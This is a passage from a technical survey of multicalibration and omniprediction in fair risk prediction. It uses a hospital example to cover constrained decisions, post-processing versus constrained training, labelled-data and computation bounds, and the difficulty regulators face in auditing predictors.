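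However, *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an omnipredictor's average score can be wrong by 0.25. Suppose half of all patients have the event, in a pattern too complicated for any rule in 𝒞 to detect. A score of 0.5 for everyone then competes with every rule in 𝒞. So does a predictor that gives 1 to the patients who will have the event and 0.5 to the rest, because it only moves scores towards the truth. Its average score is 0.75, which is 0.25 above the true rate.

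Such scores would mislead a hospital that uses them to count false alarms. Casacuberta and colleagues also study a stronger guarantee, under which the scores correctly predict how the chosen action's loss compares with each competitor's. They prove that this guarantee does require a form of calibration and a form of multiaccuracy.

### Limited capacity and parity

*Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) allows the loss and the constraints to be chosen after training. Only the groups have to be known in advance. Suppose the hospital can visit only 30% of its patients. Using the true probabilities, it would visit everyone who scores 0.9 and fill the remaining places with patients who score 0.4. The visits would reach 52% of the patients who will have the event. If the hospital also had to visit 30% of each age group, it would use the same scores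 to choose different patients, and the visits would reach 41%.

The score alone no longer determines the decision, even if it equals p*. The hospital also needs the patient's group and the distribution of scores in that group, because a patient who scores 0.4 gets a visit only if enough places remain. The hospital can estimate this distribution from unlabelled records.

Let t be the number of groups, and suppose the predictor is multicalibrated to within α/t for the groups and for each competing rule restricted to each group. Suppose also that the loss is convex and changes at a rate of at most B, and that there are limits on the average action in each group. Then the expected loss is at most 4α(B + 1) above that of the best competing rule that satisfies the same limits. With α = 0.01 and B = 1, the difference is at most 0.08.

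Hu and colleagues also found that multicalibration for the competing rules over the whole population isn't enough, so their theorem restricts the rules to each group. A constraint on the full distribution of actions, such as visits for 10% and phone calls for 20%, can further require the predictor to be calibrated on the set of patients to whom a competing rule assigns each action. Absolute and squared error don't need this extra condition, but the paper gives a counterexample for cubed error.

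This method handles many more losses and constraints than the method of Globus-Harris and colleagues, but it is worse at handling overlapping groups. Its groups must be disjoint, so the hospital has to split overlapping groups into cells, and the required precision rises with the number of cells.

Parity constraints are also open to abuse, since a lender could meet one by lending to the members of a protected group who are most likely to default. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss has a natural monotonicity property, some nearly optimal rule never favours a lower score over a higher one within a group. This result doesn't cover the last column of the table, where the groups overlap and younger patients who score 0.2 get alarms ahead of those who score 0.4.

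Some limits apply to a whole sequence of decisions, such as a budget for the year. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, study a forecaster that serves many users with different goals and limits. Each user takes the action that looks best according to the forecast and permanently drops any action that breaks one of the user's limits. A user therefore breaks each limit at most once per available action. The user also does nearly as well on average as the best fixed action that would never have broken a limit. But the forecaster needs every user's goals and limits in advance, because it removes bias separately for each decision a user might make.

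### Is it better to train with the constraint?

The fairness literature calls the second stage post-processing, and training under the constraint in-processing. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that post-processing can be far worse than in-processing. In their example, the event happens to half of all people. A protected attribute A matches the outcome 95% of the time, and another feature X matches it 90% of the time. (The paper allows a range of values.) The constraint is that both values of A have the same false positive rate and the same miss rate.

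The most accurate yes-or-no classifier copies A and ignores X. Someone who corrects it afterwards sees only its decision and A, which are identical, so they can equalize the error rates only by ignoring both and being wrong half the time. A classifier trained under the constraint could use X instead and be wrong 10% of the time.

The failure disappears if the base predictor outputs the true probabilities. Depending on X, people with A = 1 then score 0.994 or 0.679, and people with A = 0 score 0.321 or 0.006. A threshold of 0.9 for people with A = 1 and 0.1 for people with A = 0 recovers X exactly.

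Scores alone don't solve the problem if the model is too simple. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limit the model to a few features. The trained model again uses A, and correction again produces a constant. Its squared error is 0.25, compared with at most 0.09 for a model trained under the constraint. Multicalibration could repair this base predictor. People with A = 1 and X = 0 make up 7% of the population and score 0.95, but only 68% of them have the event. An audit that tests X would find that gap, which is why Globus-Harris and colleagues require calibration with respect to the competing rules.

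Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for such failures in real data. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular data sets of 49,000 to 2.3 million rows, using five fairness methods as well as ordinary training. Their main constraint was equal false positive and miss rates across four racial groups.

Earlier comparisons often required exact equality from post-processing but only approximate equality from its rivals. They also started from base models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt allowed every method the same amount of deviation from equality. To see how good each fair model's underlying scores were, they "unprocessed" it by choosing the group thresholds that made it most accurate with no constraint. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and set new thresholds for each level of parity. In every test, this matched or beat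 all the other models, within the margin of error.

This is strong evidence for setting thresholds after training, but weaker evidence for ignoring fairness during training. On three of the five main data sets, a fairness method produced the model with the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest this may be partly because such methods use more computing time. They also think that boosted trees come close to the true probabilities on tabular data, which would explain why Woodworth's cases did not arise. They did not test images or text.

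*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic tabular data generated to protect people's privacy. Post-processing gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than methods applied to the data or during training, even when its calibration data also met the privacy standard. *FedFACT* (2025), which trains models across several organizations without pooling their data, treats post-processing and training under the constraint as complementary. Post-processing needs few resources but cannot remove bias from the features a model has learned. Training under the constraint can remove that bias but needs more resources.

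Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, compared three post-processing methods with two forms of constrained training on four tabular tasks and one text task, averaging the results over five runs. Constrained training could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not achieve parity as tight as post-processing did, especially on tasks with more than two possible answers. Xian and Zhao attribute the looser parity to optimization, since constrained training may stop far from the best solution, while their post-processing step is a linear program that a computer can solve exactly.

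The choice of base model may explain part of the difference from Cruz and Hardt, who corrected the most accurate of 1,000 models on each data set. Xian and Zhao compared methods built on the same type of model. Some of the models they used were simple, such as logistic regression, and simple models are more likely to miss information that the constrained rule needs.

The two studies also differ in whether the decision rule can use the protected attribute. Cruz and Hardt's thresholds use each person's race. Xian and Zhao's main experiments withhold the protected attribute at the time of the decision, so the rule must rely on a second model that estimates group membership. The law may require this restriction. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that US consumer lenders may not use race directly.

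Errors in that model matter most when group rates must be nearly equal. If its error is 0.01 by Xian and Zhao's measure, their bound on the resulting loss of accuracy is 18 percentage points when rates may differ by up to 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.01, the bound rises to 100 points and so guarantees nothing. They also construct cases where the loss matches the bound up to a constant factor. The same errors can violate the parity constraint unless the group estimates are multicalibrated too.

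## How much labelled data the correction needs

Every repair relies on averages over labelled cases, and labels can be expensive. The hospital must follow up each patient to learn whether they had the event, so it wants the smallest calibration set that still guarantees a small multicalibration error. We use Collina and colleagues' definition of this error, which weights each group's ECE by the group's share of the population, and write ε for its target value.

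About ε⁻³ labelled cases are enough, according to a theorem from April 2026, and no method can succeed on every population with fewer, apart from factors that grow like a power of the logarithm of 1/ε. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) credits the result to a separate paper by Collina and co-authors. Plain calibration, with no groups, takes only about ε⁻². The table ignores constants and logarithms, so it shows how the number of cases grows as ε shrinks, but not exactly how many patients to recruit.

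| Target error ε | Plain calibration, ε⁻² | Multicalibration, optimal rate ε⁻³ | Multicalibration, original algorithm ε⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 1.28 billion |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 trillion |

The last column uses the rate that Okoroafor gives for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Their proof guarantees success with that many cases, but the algorithm may need far fewer in practice.

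Rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers measure error in the same way. If the hospital averages the squares of the gaps instead of their sizes, the optimal rate becomes ε⁻¹·⁵, but the hospital doesn't need less data, because a gap of 0.05 has a square of 0.0025, and 0.0025⁻¹·⁵ is again 8,000.

Small groups need a stricter target because each group's error is weighted by its size. With ε = 0.05, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients could have an ECE of 0.5. Bringing that down to 0.05 means setting ε = 0.005, and the general theorem then requires 8 million labelled patients. If the hospital cared only about this group, plain calibration within it would need about 400 of its members, or 4,000 patients in all.

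### Where the extra factor comes from

Plain calibration needs little labelled data because giving everyone the same score can satisfy it. The hospital only has to estimate its overall event rate, and the average of n outcomes is typically within about 1/√n of the true rate. Estimating the rate to within ε therefore takes about 1/ε² patients.

Multicalibration can require many different scores. Suppose the predictor uses K evenly spaced scores, so that rounding adds an error of about 1/K. For any group, we can guess whether each score is too high or too low in that group, then add up the errors at the K scores, counting each as positive if the guess was right and negative if it was wrong. The multicalibration error is the largest total over all groups and all guesses.

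With |G| groups there are |G| · 2ᴷ such tests. The sampling noise in the worst of them is about the square root of ln(number of tests)/n, so the total error is roughly

1/K + √((K + ln|G|)/n).

Setting K to about 1/ε makes the first term small enough, and the second then requires

n ≈ (1/ε + ln|G|)/ε².

The number of patients needed depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 9,400 patients for thirty groups and about 13,500 for a million. The second term exceeds the first only when there are more than about 485 million groups.

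Some classes contain infinitely many groups, such as all groups defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of lab results. For these classes, the VC dimension d, a measure of how rich a class is, replaces ln|G|, and the rate becomes ε⁻³ + d/ε². This rate assumes unlimited computing time, and efficient algorithms may need more data.

### Why no method can do better

The proof that ε⁻³ cases are necessary uses a family of nearly identical populations. Each could consist of m equally common kinds of patient, numbered in order of risk. The odd-numbered kinds have known event rates that rise in equal steps. Each even-numbered kind has either the same rate as the kind before it or a slightly higher one, and the learner has to work out which. With 16 kinds and rates starting at 0.25, the known steps can be about 0.016 and the hidden rises about 0.004. For larger m, both shrink in proportion to 1/m.

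The proof uses only patterns of hidden rises that differ from one another in a fixed fraction of places. The number of these patterns still grows exponentially with m.

Event rates rise with a patient's number, so among the patients who receive a given score v, there is one cut-off below which v is too high and above which it is too low. These errors may cancel over all the patients with that score, but they can't cancel in a group that contains only patients numbered below the cut-off. A list with one group for every cut-off would therefore force the scores close to the true rates.

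Such a list would need about m groups. The proof uses only about (log 1/ε)⁴, chosen so that their weighted sums approximate every cut-off. The average distance between the scores and the true rates is then at most about log m times the multicalibration error.

A predictor this accurate reveals every hidden rise in the staircase. Any two staircases in the family differ on average by at least a constant times 1/m, so if the scores are much closer than that to the true rates, only one staircase fits them.

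Finding those rises across m kinds of patient takes about m³ patients, because detecting a difference of 1/m in one kind's event rate takes about m² patients of that kind. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, shows that combining evidence across kinds can't substantially reduce this total. Each labelled patient supplies at most about 1/m² units of information about the pattern of rises, which contains about m units, so any method needs about m³ patients. The argument works for m up to about 1/ε, ignoring logarithms, which gives a requirement of about ε⁻³ patients.

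### When fewer cases are enough

The staircase argument works only if the list of groups grows slowly as ε shrinks. If the list is fixed at k groups, they divide the patients into at most 2ᵏ cells, and the hospital can recalibrate each cell separately, using about 2ᵏ/ε² labelled patients in total.

At ε = 0.05, the hospital's four cells need about 1,600 patients instead of 8,000. Twenty groups that fill all their possible cells would need about 420 million. Working cell by cell then needs less data than the other method only when ε is below about one in a million. The ε⁻² rate for fixed lists is therefore correct as ε approaches zero, but it is useful only when the groups form few cells.

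The ε⁻³ bound also describes the hardest population, which a real hospital's patients may not resemble. The gap between hard and easy populations is clearest in work on cases that arrive one at a time, possibly from a changing population. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about ε⁻³ cases are unavoidable there too. If group membership can depend on the score as well as the patient, three non-overlapping groups are enough to make the problem this hard.

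*Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that needs fewer cases when the outcomes follow a simple pattern. Suppose a hospital predicts which of ten wards each patient will need. In the worst case, reaching an error of ε = 0.05 takes about 20¹¹ patients, or 200 trillion. If every patient's true probabilities are a blend of the same two profiles, in proportions that vary by patient, the probabilities lie on a line and the method needs about 10/ε³ patients, or 80,000. If the probabilities are the same for every patient, it needs about 10/ε², or 4,000.

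The method doesn't require the pattern as an input. It starts with a single forecast and adds a new one only when an average of observed outcomes is far enough from the existing forecasts. If the true probabilities lie on a line, the method needs few forecasts. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better on patterns of this kind.

### The cost of stricter requirements

Some demands need more labelled data because they involve more distinct predictions. If the managers' score and the geriatrician's only have to be calibrated separately, the hospital can label the same 8,000 patients for both outcomes. Calibrating the two scores as a pair takes more patients, because K possible values for each score make K² pairs. Replacing K with K² in the noise formula makes the number of patients needed grow as ε⁻⁴ instead of ε⁻³.

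If a prediction consists of d averages that can each take K values, it can take Kᵈ values in total, and the optimal rate for the amount of labelled data is ε^−(d + 2). *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) had already noted that when a predictor gives a probability to each possible outcome, or class label, the data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

The same exponent applies to chains of properties, where each property makes sense only once the earlier ones are fixed. Lu and colleagues prove that k such properties require about ε⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ cases, and that this many are enough for any list of groups that isn't extremely long. Their proof extends the staircase to a k-dimensional grid with m values along each side. This gives mᵏ hidden differences to find, and each still takes about m² patients.

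| What the prediction contains | Rate | Cases at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| An average, or a quantile such as the bed manager's 90% point | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
| Two averages, calibrated as a pair | ε⁻⁴ | 160,000 |
| A quantile and its expected shortfall | ε⁻⁴ | 160,000 |
| Mean, variance and skewness | ε⁻⁵ | 3.2 million |

The quantile rates assume that outcomes are spread out enough for the quantile to be well defined. The higher exponents come from requiring calibration among patients whose entire predictions are the same, so an owner who can accept a weaker condition may be able to avoid them.

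Swap multicalibration is stricter in a different way. Ordinary multicalibration adds up the errors at all scores within one group, then takes the worst group. The swap version takes the worst group separately for each score and adds up the results:

Σᵥ max over G of |E[1{x in G} · 1{f(x) = v} · (y − v)]| ≤ ε.

Suppose a predictor uses two scores. The over-65s contribute an error of 0.04 only at the lower score, and the north clinic contributes an error of 0.04 only at the higher one. The ordinary error is 0.04, but the swap error is 0.08.

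A test can now use a different group for each of the K scores, so the number of tests rises from |G| · 2ᴷ to (2|G|)ᴷ, and its logarithm rises from about K + ln|G| to about K ln|G|. For a class of VC dimension d, Okoroafor proves that about d/ε³ cases are enough and that some classes need that many. With d = 20 and ε = 0.05, this is 160,000 cases, compared with 16,000 for ordinary multicalibration.

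Checking a finished predictor may take as much labelled data as building one. Okoroafor shows that about (d + K)/ε² labelled cases are enough to estimate the ordinary error of a predictor with K scores. If K is about 1/ε, this equals the number needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor from scratch. The best lower bound in the same paper is about √d/ε², so a check that needs fewer cases may exist.

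### Random and fixed scores

The first methods to reach the ε⁻³ rate score each patient with a stored predictor picked at random, as the game between two no-regret players does. Noarov and Roth object that this makes a system harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce. The best earlier guarantee for fixed scores, from Haghtalab and colleagues, required about ε⁻⁶ cases, or 64 million at ε = 0.05.

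One remedy is to make the random choice for each possible patient record in advance and keep it. This works if records are so detailed that patients rarely share one, because each choice then affects few patients and the choices average out. It can fail when many patients have the same record.

Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common kinds of patient. The event never happens to the first kind and always happens to the second. A random predictor gives patients of the first kind a score of 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. The predictor is calibrated, because a third of the patients who score 1/3 are of the second kind, as are two thirds of those who score 2/3. But if it must give all patients of the same kind the same one of these two scores, its ECE is at least 1/6.

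In that example the hospital could measure the event rate for each kind, so it might try measuring the rates for common records and fixing the random choices for rare ones. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the hospital has 8,000 labelled patients. Measuring a rate to within 0.05 takes about 400 patients with the same record, or 5% of the sample. Fixing the choices is safe only for records shared by fewer than about one in 8,000 patients. A record shared by 1% of patients appears about 80 times, so neither method works for it. The hospital would need about ε⁻⁵ labelled patients, or 3.2 million, for one of the two methods to work for every record.

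Noarov and Roth instead let the amount of randomness depend on how often a record appears:

1. One part of the data gives a confidence interval for each record's event rate. The interval is narrow for common records and runs from 0 to 1 for records that never appeared.
2. A second part trains a random predictor that may only use scores in or near each record's interval.
3. A third part divides the records that never appeared into small cells. The method then makes one random choice for each cell and for each record it has seen, and keeps it.

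The scores to choose from are nearly equal for a common record, and though they may be far apart for a rare one, few patients are affected. The resulting fixed predictor needs about (1/ε + ln|G|)/ε² cases, so random scores have no real advantage for multicalibration.

They do have one for a weaker requirement. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study overall calibration combined with multiaccuracy. Random scores can achieve this with about ln|G|/ε² + ε⁻²·⁵ cases. Fixed scores need about

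ln|G|/ε² + (ln|G|)^(1/3) · ε^(−8/3),

provided the list of groups isn't very short. For thirty groups at ε = 0.05, the last terms of the two expressions are about 1,800 and 4,400.

Random scores help because rounding at random can leave every group's average unchanged. Suppose the allowed scores are 0.4 and 0.5 and the unrounded score is 0.43. Always rounding to 0.4 makes the score 0.03 too low, but choosing 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3 keeps the average at 0.43. With well-chosen spacing, the calibration errors at neighbouring scores also nearly cancel, and rounding to K scores adds an error of about 1/K² instead of 1/K. The predictor then needs only about 1/√ε different scores, so K/ε² becomes ε⁻²·⁵.

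An owner who only wants good decisions under many losses can use fewer labelled cases. Noarov and Roth also construct fixed omnipredictors from about ln|C|/ε² cases, where C is a finite list of tests derived from the losses and the competing rules. This avoids the extra factor of 1/ε, but an omnipredictor's scores may not be reliable as probabilities.

### Correcting without complete labels

Hospitals often have records of patients who had an event but don't know which of the others stayed healthy, because some may have been treated elsewhere. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to measure and repair constraint violations using such incomplete information.

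Let t(x) be 1 for patients to whom a constraint applies, meaning those in the right group and score range, and 0 for everyone else. If π is the overall event rate, then

E[t(x) · (y − f(x))] = π · E[t(x) | event] − E[t(x) · f(x)].

The first term on the right uses only patients who had the event, and the second uses records and scores but no outcomes, so no patient has to be confirmed healthy.

The calculation for the hospital's base predictor and the constraint for patients over 65 uses an event rate of 0.475. Of the patients who have the event, 68.4% are over 65, so the first term is 0.684 × 0.475 ≈ 0.325. The second term is 0.5 × 0.475 = 0.2375. The difference is 0.0875, the same violation that complete labels gave.

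The calculation requires the right value of π. If the hospital took the event rate to be 0.4, it would estimate the violation as 0.036, less than half the true figure, and collecting more records would not correct the mistake. The patients with known events must also be a random sample of all patients who have an event. If the hospital hears mainly about the most serious events, the first term will be biased towards the groups that suffer them.

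A similar calculation works without individual labels, given two sets of patients with different, known event rates. Suppose the event happens to 60% of patients at one clinic and 40% at another. Three times an average at the first clinic minus twice the same average at the second gives the average among patients who have the event. This assumes that patients with the event are alike at both clinics, and so are patients without it. The multipliers magnify sampling noise, and they grow as the two rates get closer. Futami and Ishida treat a third case, in which the data contain only patients who had the event, each with an estimate of how likely the event was.

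For a fixed predictor and n cases from each source, the error in estimating the largest violation is of order

√(ln(2 · number of groups · number of score ranges)/n).

This covers one group and one score range at a time, whereas the ε⁻³ rate is for bounding the sum of violations over all ranges. To guarantee a sum of 0.05 over twenty ranges in this way, each violation must be estimated to within 0.0025, which takes about 160,000 cases from each source, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

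Their correction method, weak-label multicalibration boost, finds and repairs violations using these estimates instead of the usual averages. In experiments on real data, the estimates could track those from complete labels. Predictors trained on incomplete labels were often less well calibrated than those trained on complete ones. Correction with incomplete labels could also improve predictors trained on complete labels, so someone who has used all their complete labels for training may still be able to correct the model with incomplete ones.

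## How much computation the correction and its checking need

A longer list of groups adds little to the labelled data that multicalibration needs, but a great deal to the computing time. Suppose the hospital records 100 yes-or-no facts about each patient and lists every group that four of them can describe, such as women over 65 who smoke and have diabetes. There are about 63 million such groups, and about 18 quadrillion if each group is described by ten facts. At the optimal rate, a target error of ε = 0.05 requires about 15,000 labelled patients for the shorter list and 23,000 for the longer one. A computer that checks a million groups a second would take about a minute to check the shorter list and 560 years to check the longer one.

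Nearly all of this time goes into the audit, since a longer list doesn't raise the limit on the number of patches. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues finds each violation by going through the list, so its running time grows in proportion to the list's length. Handling a very large class of groups requires a faster way to find the next violation.

### Searching without a list

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. Each group is represented by a function c(x) that is 1 for members and −1 for everyone else, and each case has a label z between −1 and 1. If some group in the class has a correlation E[c(x) · z] above ρ, a weak agnostic learner must return a function h(x), also between −1 and 1, whose correlation with z is above some smaller number τ. This h need not be a group in the class. "Agnostic" means that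 no group is assumed to fit the labels well. "Weak" means that h only has to do slightly better than chance. For example, if h and the labels are all 1 or −1, a correlation of 0.02 means that h is right 51% of the time.

Such a learner can replace the list in the repair loop:

1. Take the cases in one score range. If their average score is off, shift them all to correct it.
2. Label each of these cases (y − f(x))/2, and label all other cases 0.
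3. Run the learner on these labels, then again with the signs reversed to look for scores that are too high.
4. If it returns a function h, move the scores in the range by a small multiple of h(x), up or down according to the run that found it. Otherwise go on to the next range.

The first step makes the labels average about zero, so a group's correlation with them is the amount by which it violates the constraint. For the hospital's base predictor, the patients over 65 have a correlation of 0.0875, the same figure as before. The learner might instead return a function that is 1 for patients over 65 at the north clinic and 0 for everyone else, which has a correlation of 0.053. Those patients are not a group on the list, but raising their scores still brings the predictor closer to the truth. Each step lowers the squared error by an amount of order τ², so the loop ends after at most about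 1/τ² steps.

The weak learner must be more sensitive than its name suggests. The proof requires it to detect correlations as small as α²λγ/2, where α is the tolerance, λ the width of a range and γ the share of the smallest group. If all three are 0.1, this threshold is 0.00005.

The reduction also works in the other direction, so a fast method for multicalibration would give a fast weak agnostic learner. The learner trains a predictor f on labels between −1 and 1, multicalibrated for the class and for the whole population, and uses the sign of f(x) as h. Among cases that score v, the average label is about v, so the sign's correlation with the labels is about |v| in those cases and about E|f(x)| overall. If some group in the class correlates with the labels, multicalibration forces the scores in that group away from zero, so E|f(x)| can't be small. When the group is tiny or the labels lean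 heavily one way, a constant h is good enough. The proof gives a correlation of at least ρ/4 − 4α.

In the hospital, patients who have the event get the label 1 and the others get −1. Being over 65 then has a correlation of 0.35 with the labels. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the true probabilities are −0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.8, and their signs have a correlation of 0.45 with the labels.

The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors, and researchers regard agnostic learning as very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time for multicalibration must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. This rules out a method whose time always grows only with the logarithm of that number, though growth with its square root may be possible. The exceptions are classes with a structure that a learner can exploit, and populations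 where p* is simple enough to learn directly, without the search.

### What a perfect search routine would achieve

Okoroafor assumes an ERM oracle, which sets aside the difficulty of the search. The oracle takes a set of cases with positive or negative weights and returns the function h in the class whose values, each 1 or −1, have the largest weighted sum. That leaves only the labelled cases and the calls to the oracle to count.

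Even a perfect oracle doesn't measure multicalibration error directly. Each call can find the worst group only for one guess about which scores are too high in that group and which are too low. With 20 scores, there are about a million possible guesses.

Okoroafor replaces them with 64 guesses from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows. Suppose a group has biases of 0.02, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.02 at four scores, so their absolute values add up to 0.08. The matrix for four scores has the rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +. No row matches the signs of the biases, but multiplying the biases by the signs in any row and adding the results gives 0.04 or −0.04, which is half the total in absolute value. With m scores, at least one row gives a sum whose absolute value is at least 1/√m of the total.

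The algorithm therefore has to bring every test down to about ε/√m to guarantee a total below ε. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so this takes m times as many cases, and m is about 1/ε. The number of cases needed therefore rises from d/ε² to d/ε³, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Earlier oracle-based methods needed about ε⁻⁷ cases or more.

The number of calls is about d/ε⁶. For d = 20 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the hospital would need 160,000 labelled patients and 1.28 billion calls, each a search over up to 160,000 weighted cases. The algorithm is efficient in the theoretical sense because the amount of computation is polynomial, but no hospital could run it with these values. Whether fewer calls would be enough is an open question.

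### The price of not seeing the class

A learner that can go through the whole class needs about ε⁻³ + d/ε² cases. Okoroafor proves that a learner limited to polynomially many oracle calls needs more, about d/ε³ ignoring logarithmic factors, when d is between about 1/ε and some polynomial in 1/ε. If d is ε⁻², for example, the oracle learner needs about ε⁻⁵ cases and the learner that goes through the whole class needs about ε⁻⁴, which at ε = 0.05 are 3.2 million and 160,000.

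The proof hides the useful groups from the oracle's user. It arranges the patients in about 1/ε blocks, each with about d kinds of patient. Every kind has an event rate slightly above or slightly below the middle of its block, and the learner doesn't know which. The class contains three sorts of function:

- Some are constant on each block, and they force the scores to stay near the middles of the blocks.
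- A few follow the hidden pattern of highs and lows, so they expose any predictor that hasn't learned the pattern.
- A huge number are random. Whatever weights the learner submits without knowing the pattern, some random function scores at least as well as the revealing ones, and the oracle returns that one.

The oracle's answers therefore never reveal the pattern. The learner has to work out about d/ε highs and lows from labelled cases, and each takes about 1/ε² cases, for a total of about d/ε³.

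This limit applies to learners that can access the class only through an oracle. It doesn't apply to any class that someone could write down, because a description of the class would reveal the pattern. A hospital whose groups are small decision trees may be able to use the structure of those trees. It can also use more computation to reduce the data it needs, since an oracle learner reaches the lower rate too if it makes around 2^(1/ε) calls per case to try every guess about the signs. For swap multicalibration, the best known oracle method needs d/ε⁴ cases, and nobody knows whether d/ε³ is possible.

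### How large the corrected predictor becomes

Every patch makes the stored predictor larger. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if testing membership in a group takes a circuit of size s, a circuit of size about s/(α⁴γ) can compute the corrected scores.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* derives a lower limit from cryptography. Cryptographers study how to fake a few leaked bits about a secret so that no test on a given list can distinguish them from the real ones. A multiaccurate predictor does the same with outcomes, because the group functions on the list cannot distinguish real outcomes from those drawn from its scores. A known lower bound for faking leaked bits therefore also applies to multiaccurate predictors. In the worst case, a multiaccurate predictor must evaluate the group functions on the order of ℓ/ε² times per prediction, where ℓ is the number of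 possible outcomes. For two outcomes and ε = 0.05, this is about 800 evaluations, ignoring constants. Multicalibrated predictors need at least as many.

The bound assumes that the predictor uses the group functions as black boxes and applies them only to the case it is scoring, as all the standard algorithms do. Under those conditions, no predictor is smaller than the tests it has to pass, unlike pseudorandom generators in cryptography, which are small programs whose output passes tests much larger than themselves. For multiaccuracy, the limit on the number of patches also grows as 1/ε², so the ordinary repair loop is about as compact as possible in the worst case.

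Okoroafor's predictors are larger. To give one patient a random score, the predictor evaluates about ε⁻³ functions, or 8,000 at ε = 0.05. The version with fixed scores also has to store about ε⁻³ + d/ε² training inputs. With d = 20 and the same ε, that means 16,000 patient records. If the hospital shared the predictor, it would have to share those records too.

### Checking a predictor that someone else built

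Suppose a regulator requires a multicalibration error of at most 0.05 for some large class of groups, and a company submits a predictor. Okoroafor proves that for some classes, checking the predictor is harder than building it. Estimating a given predictor's error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, even if the oracle runs in linear time, so a fast method would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Learning a multicalibrated predictor for the same class takes polynomial time.

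The proof starts from one of those problems, MAX-CUT, in which the points of a network must be divided into two sets so that as many links as possible run between the sets. The proof turns each point into a score and each link into three kinds of patient. A guess about the signs of the biases puts every score in one of the two sets, and the best group for that guess collects a contribution from each link that runs between the sets. Anyone who could estimate the multicalibration error could therefore estimate the largest possible number of links between the sets.

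The developer avoids this problem because they choose the predictor, and can make all 64 Hadamard test values so low that the total must be small. The regulator can't change the predictor, so the tests may not settle whether it complies. With 20 scores, the true error can be up to 4.5 times the largest test value. Ignoring sampling error, a largest value below 0.011 proves that the predictor complies, one above 0.05 proves that it doesn't, and one in between is inconclusive.

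The table gives the regulator's options for 20 scores, d = 20 and a sampling error of 0.05, again without constants and logarithms.

| What the regulator estimates | Oracle calls | Labelled cases | What the estimate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, trying every guess | 1 million | 16,000 | The error itself |
| Ordinary error, Hadamard tests | 64 | 8,000 | The error to within a factor of 4.5 |
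| Swap error | 40 | 160,000 | An upper limit, up to 20 times too high |

Trying every guess is feasible when there are few scores. Ten scores need only 1,024 calls, so a regulator could require companies to round their scores. Swap error is easy to compute because each score has its own worst group, which two oracle calls can find. A regulator could therefore enforce a limit on swap error, although a predictor with a small ordinary error may fail it. Rounding helps here too, but the swap error it guarantees can be much larger than the ordinary error. A predictor with an ordinary error of 0.01, rounded to ten scores, will have a swap error of at most 0.15.

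A third kind of rule would limit each group's bias at each score separately, much as the original definition of multicalibration does. This rule also takes only two calls per score, because the hardness comes from adding up one group's errors across all the scores.

Checking is easy when the list of groups is short. If the rule names thirty groups, the regulator can compute the error in each one and take the largest. Checking a complaint about one group is also easy. A patients' association that suspects the predictor is wrong about a particular group can measure the error on fresh cases from that group, without any search. A regulator could therefore invite challenges, as bias bounties do, but a lack of successful challenges would be little evidence that the predictor is accurate for groups nobody tested.

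### Which measures a sample can settle

Some measures of multicalibration error cannot be estimated, however much computing power the regulator has. They come from attempts to fix a defect in the expected calibration error (ECE), which can jump when the scores barely change. For example, if half of all patients always have the event, the other half never do, and everyone scores 0.5, the ECE is 0. If the first half's scores rise to 0.501 and the second half's fall to 0.499, the ECE jumps to 0.499, even though the scores have become slightly more accurate.

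A steadier measure is the distance to calibration, the average amount the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. In this example it is at most 0.001. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) ask in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* whether the idea extends to many groups. They want a measure that reflects how far the predictor is from a perfectly multicalibrated one and that we can estimate from a finite sample. Each of the obvious candidates fails to meet one of these requirements.

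Suppose three equally common kinds of patient have event rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + a. One group contains the first two kinds, another contains the last two, and the predictor gives everyone 0.5. If a is exactly 0, both groups have an event rate of 0.5 and the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated. If a is even slightly above 0, the second group's rate is no longer 0.5. Because the groups share the second kind of patient, the only perfectly multicalibrated predictor is then p* itself, which is more than 0.3 away from the current predictor. To tell a distance of 0 from a distance of 0.3, the regulator would have to know whether a is exactly 0, and no finite sample can show that.

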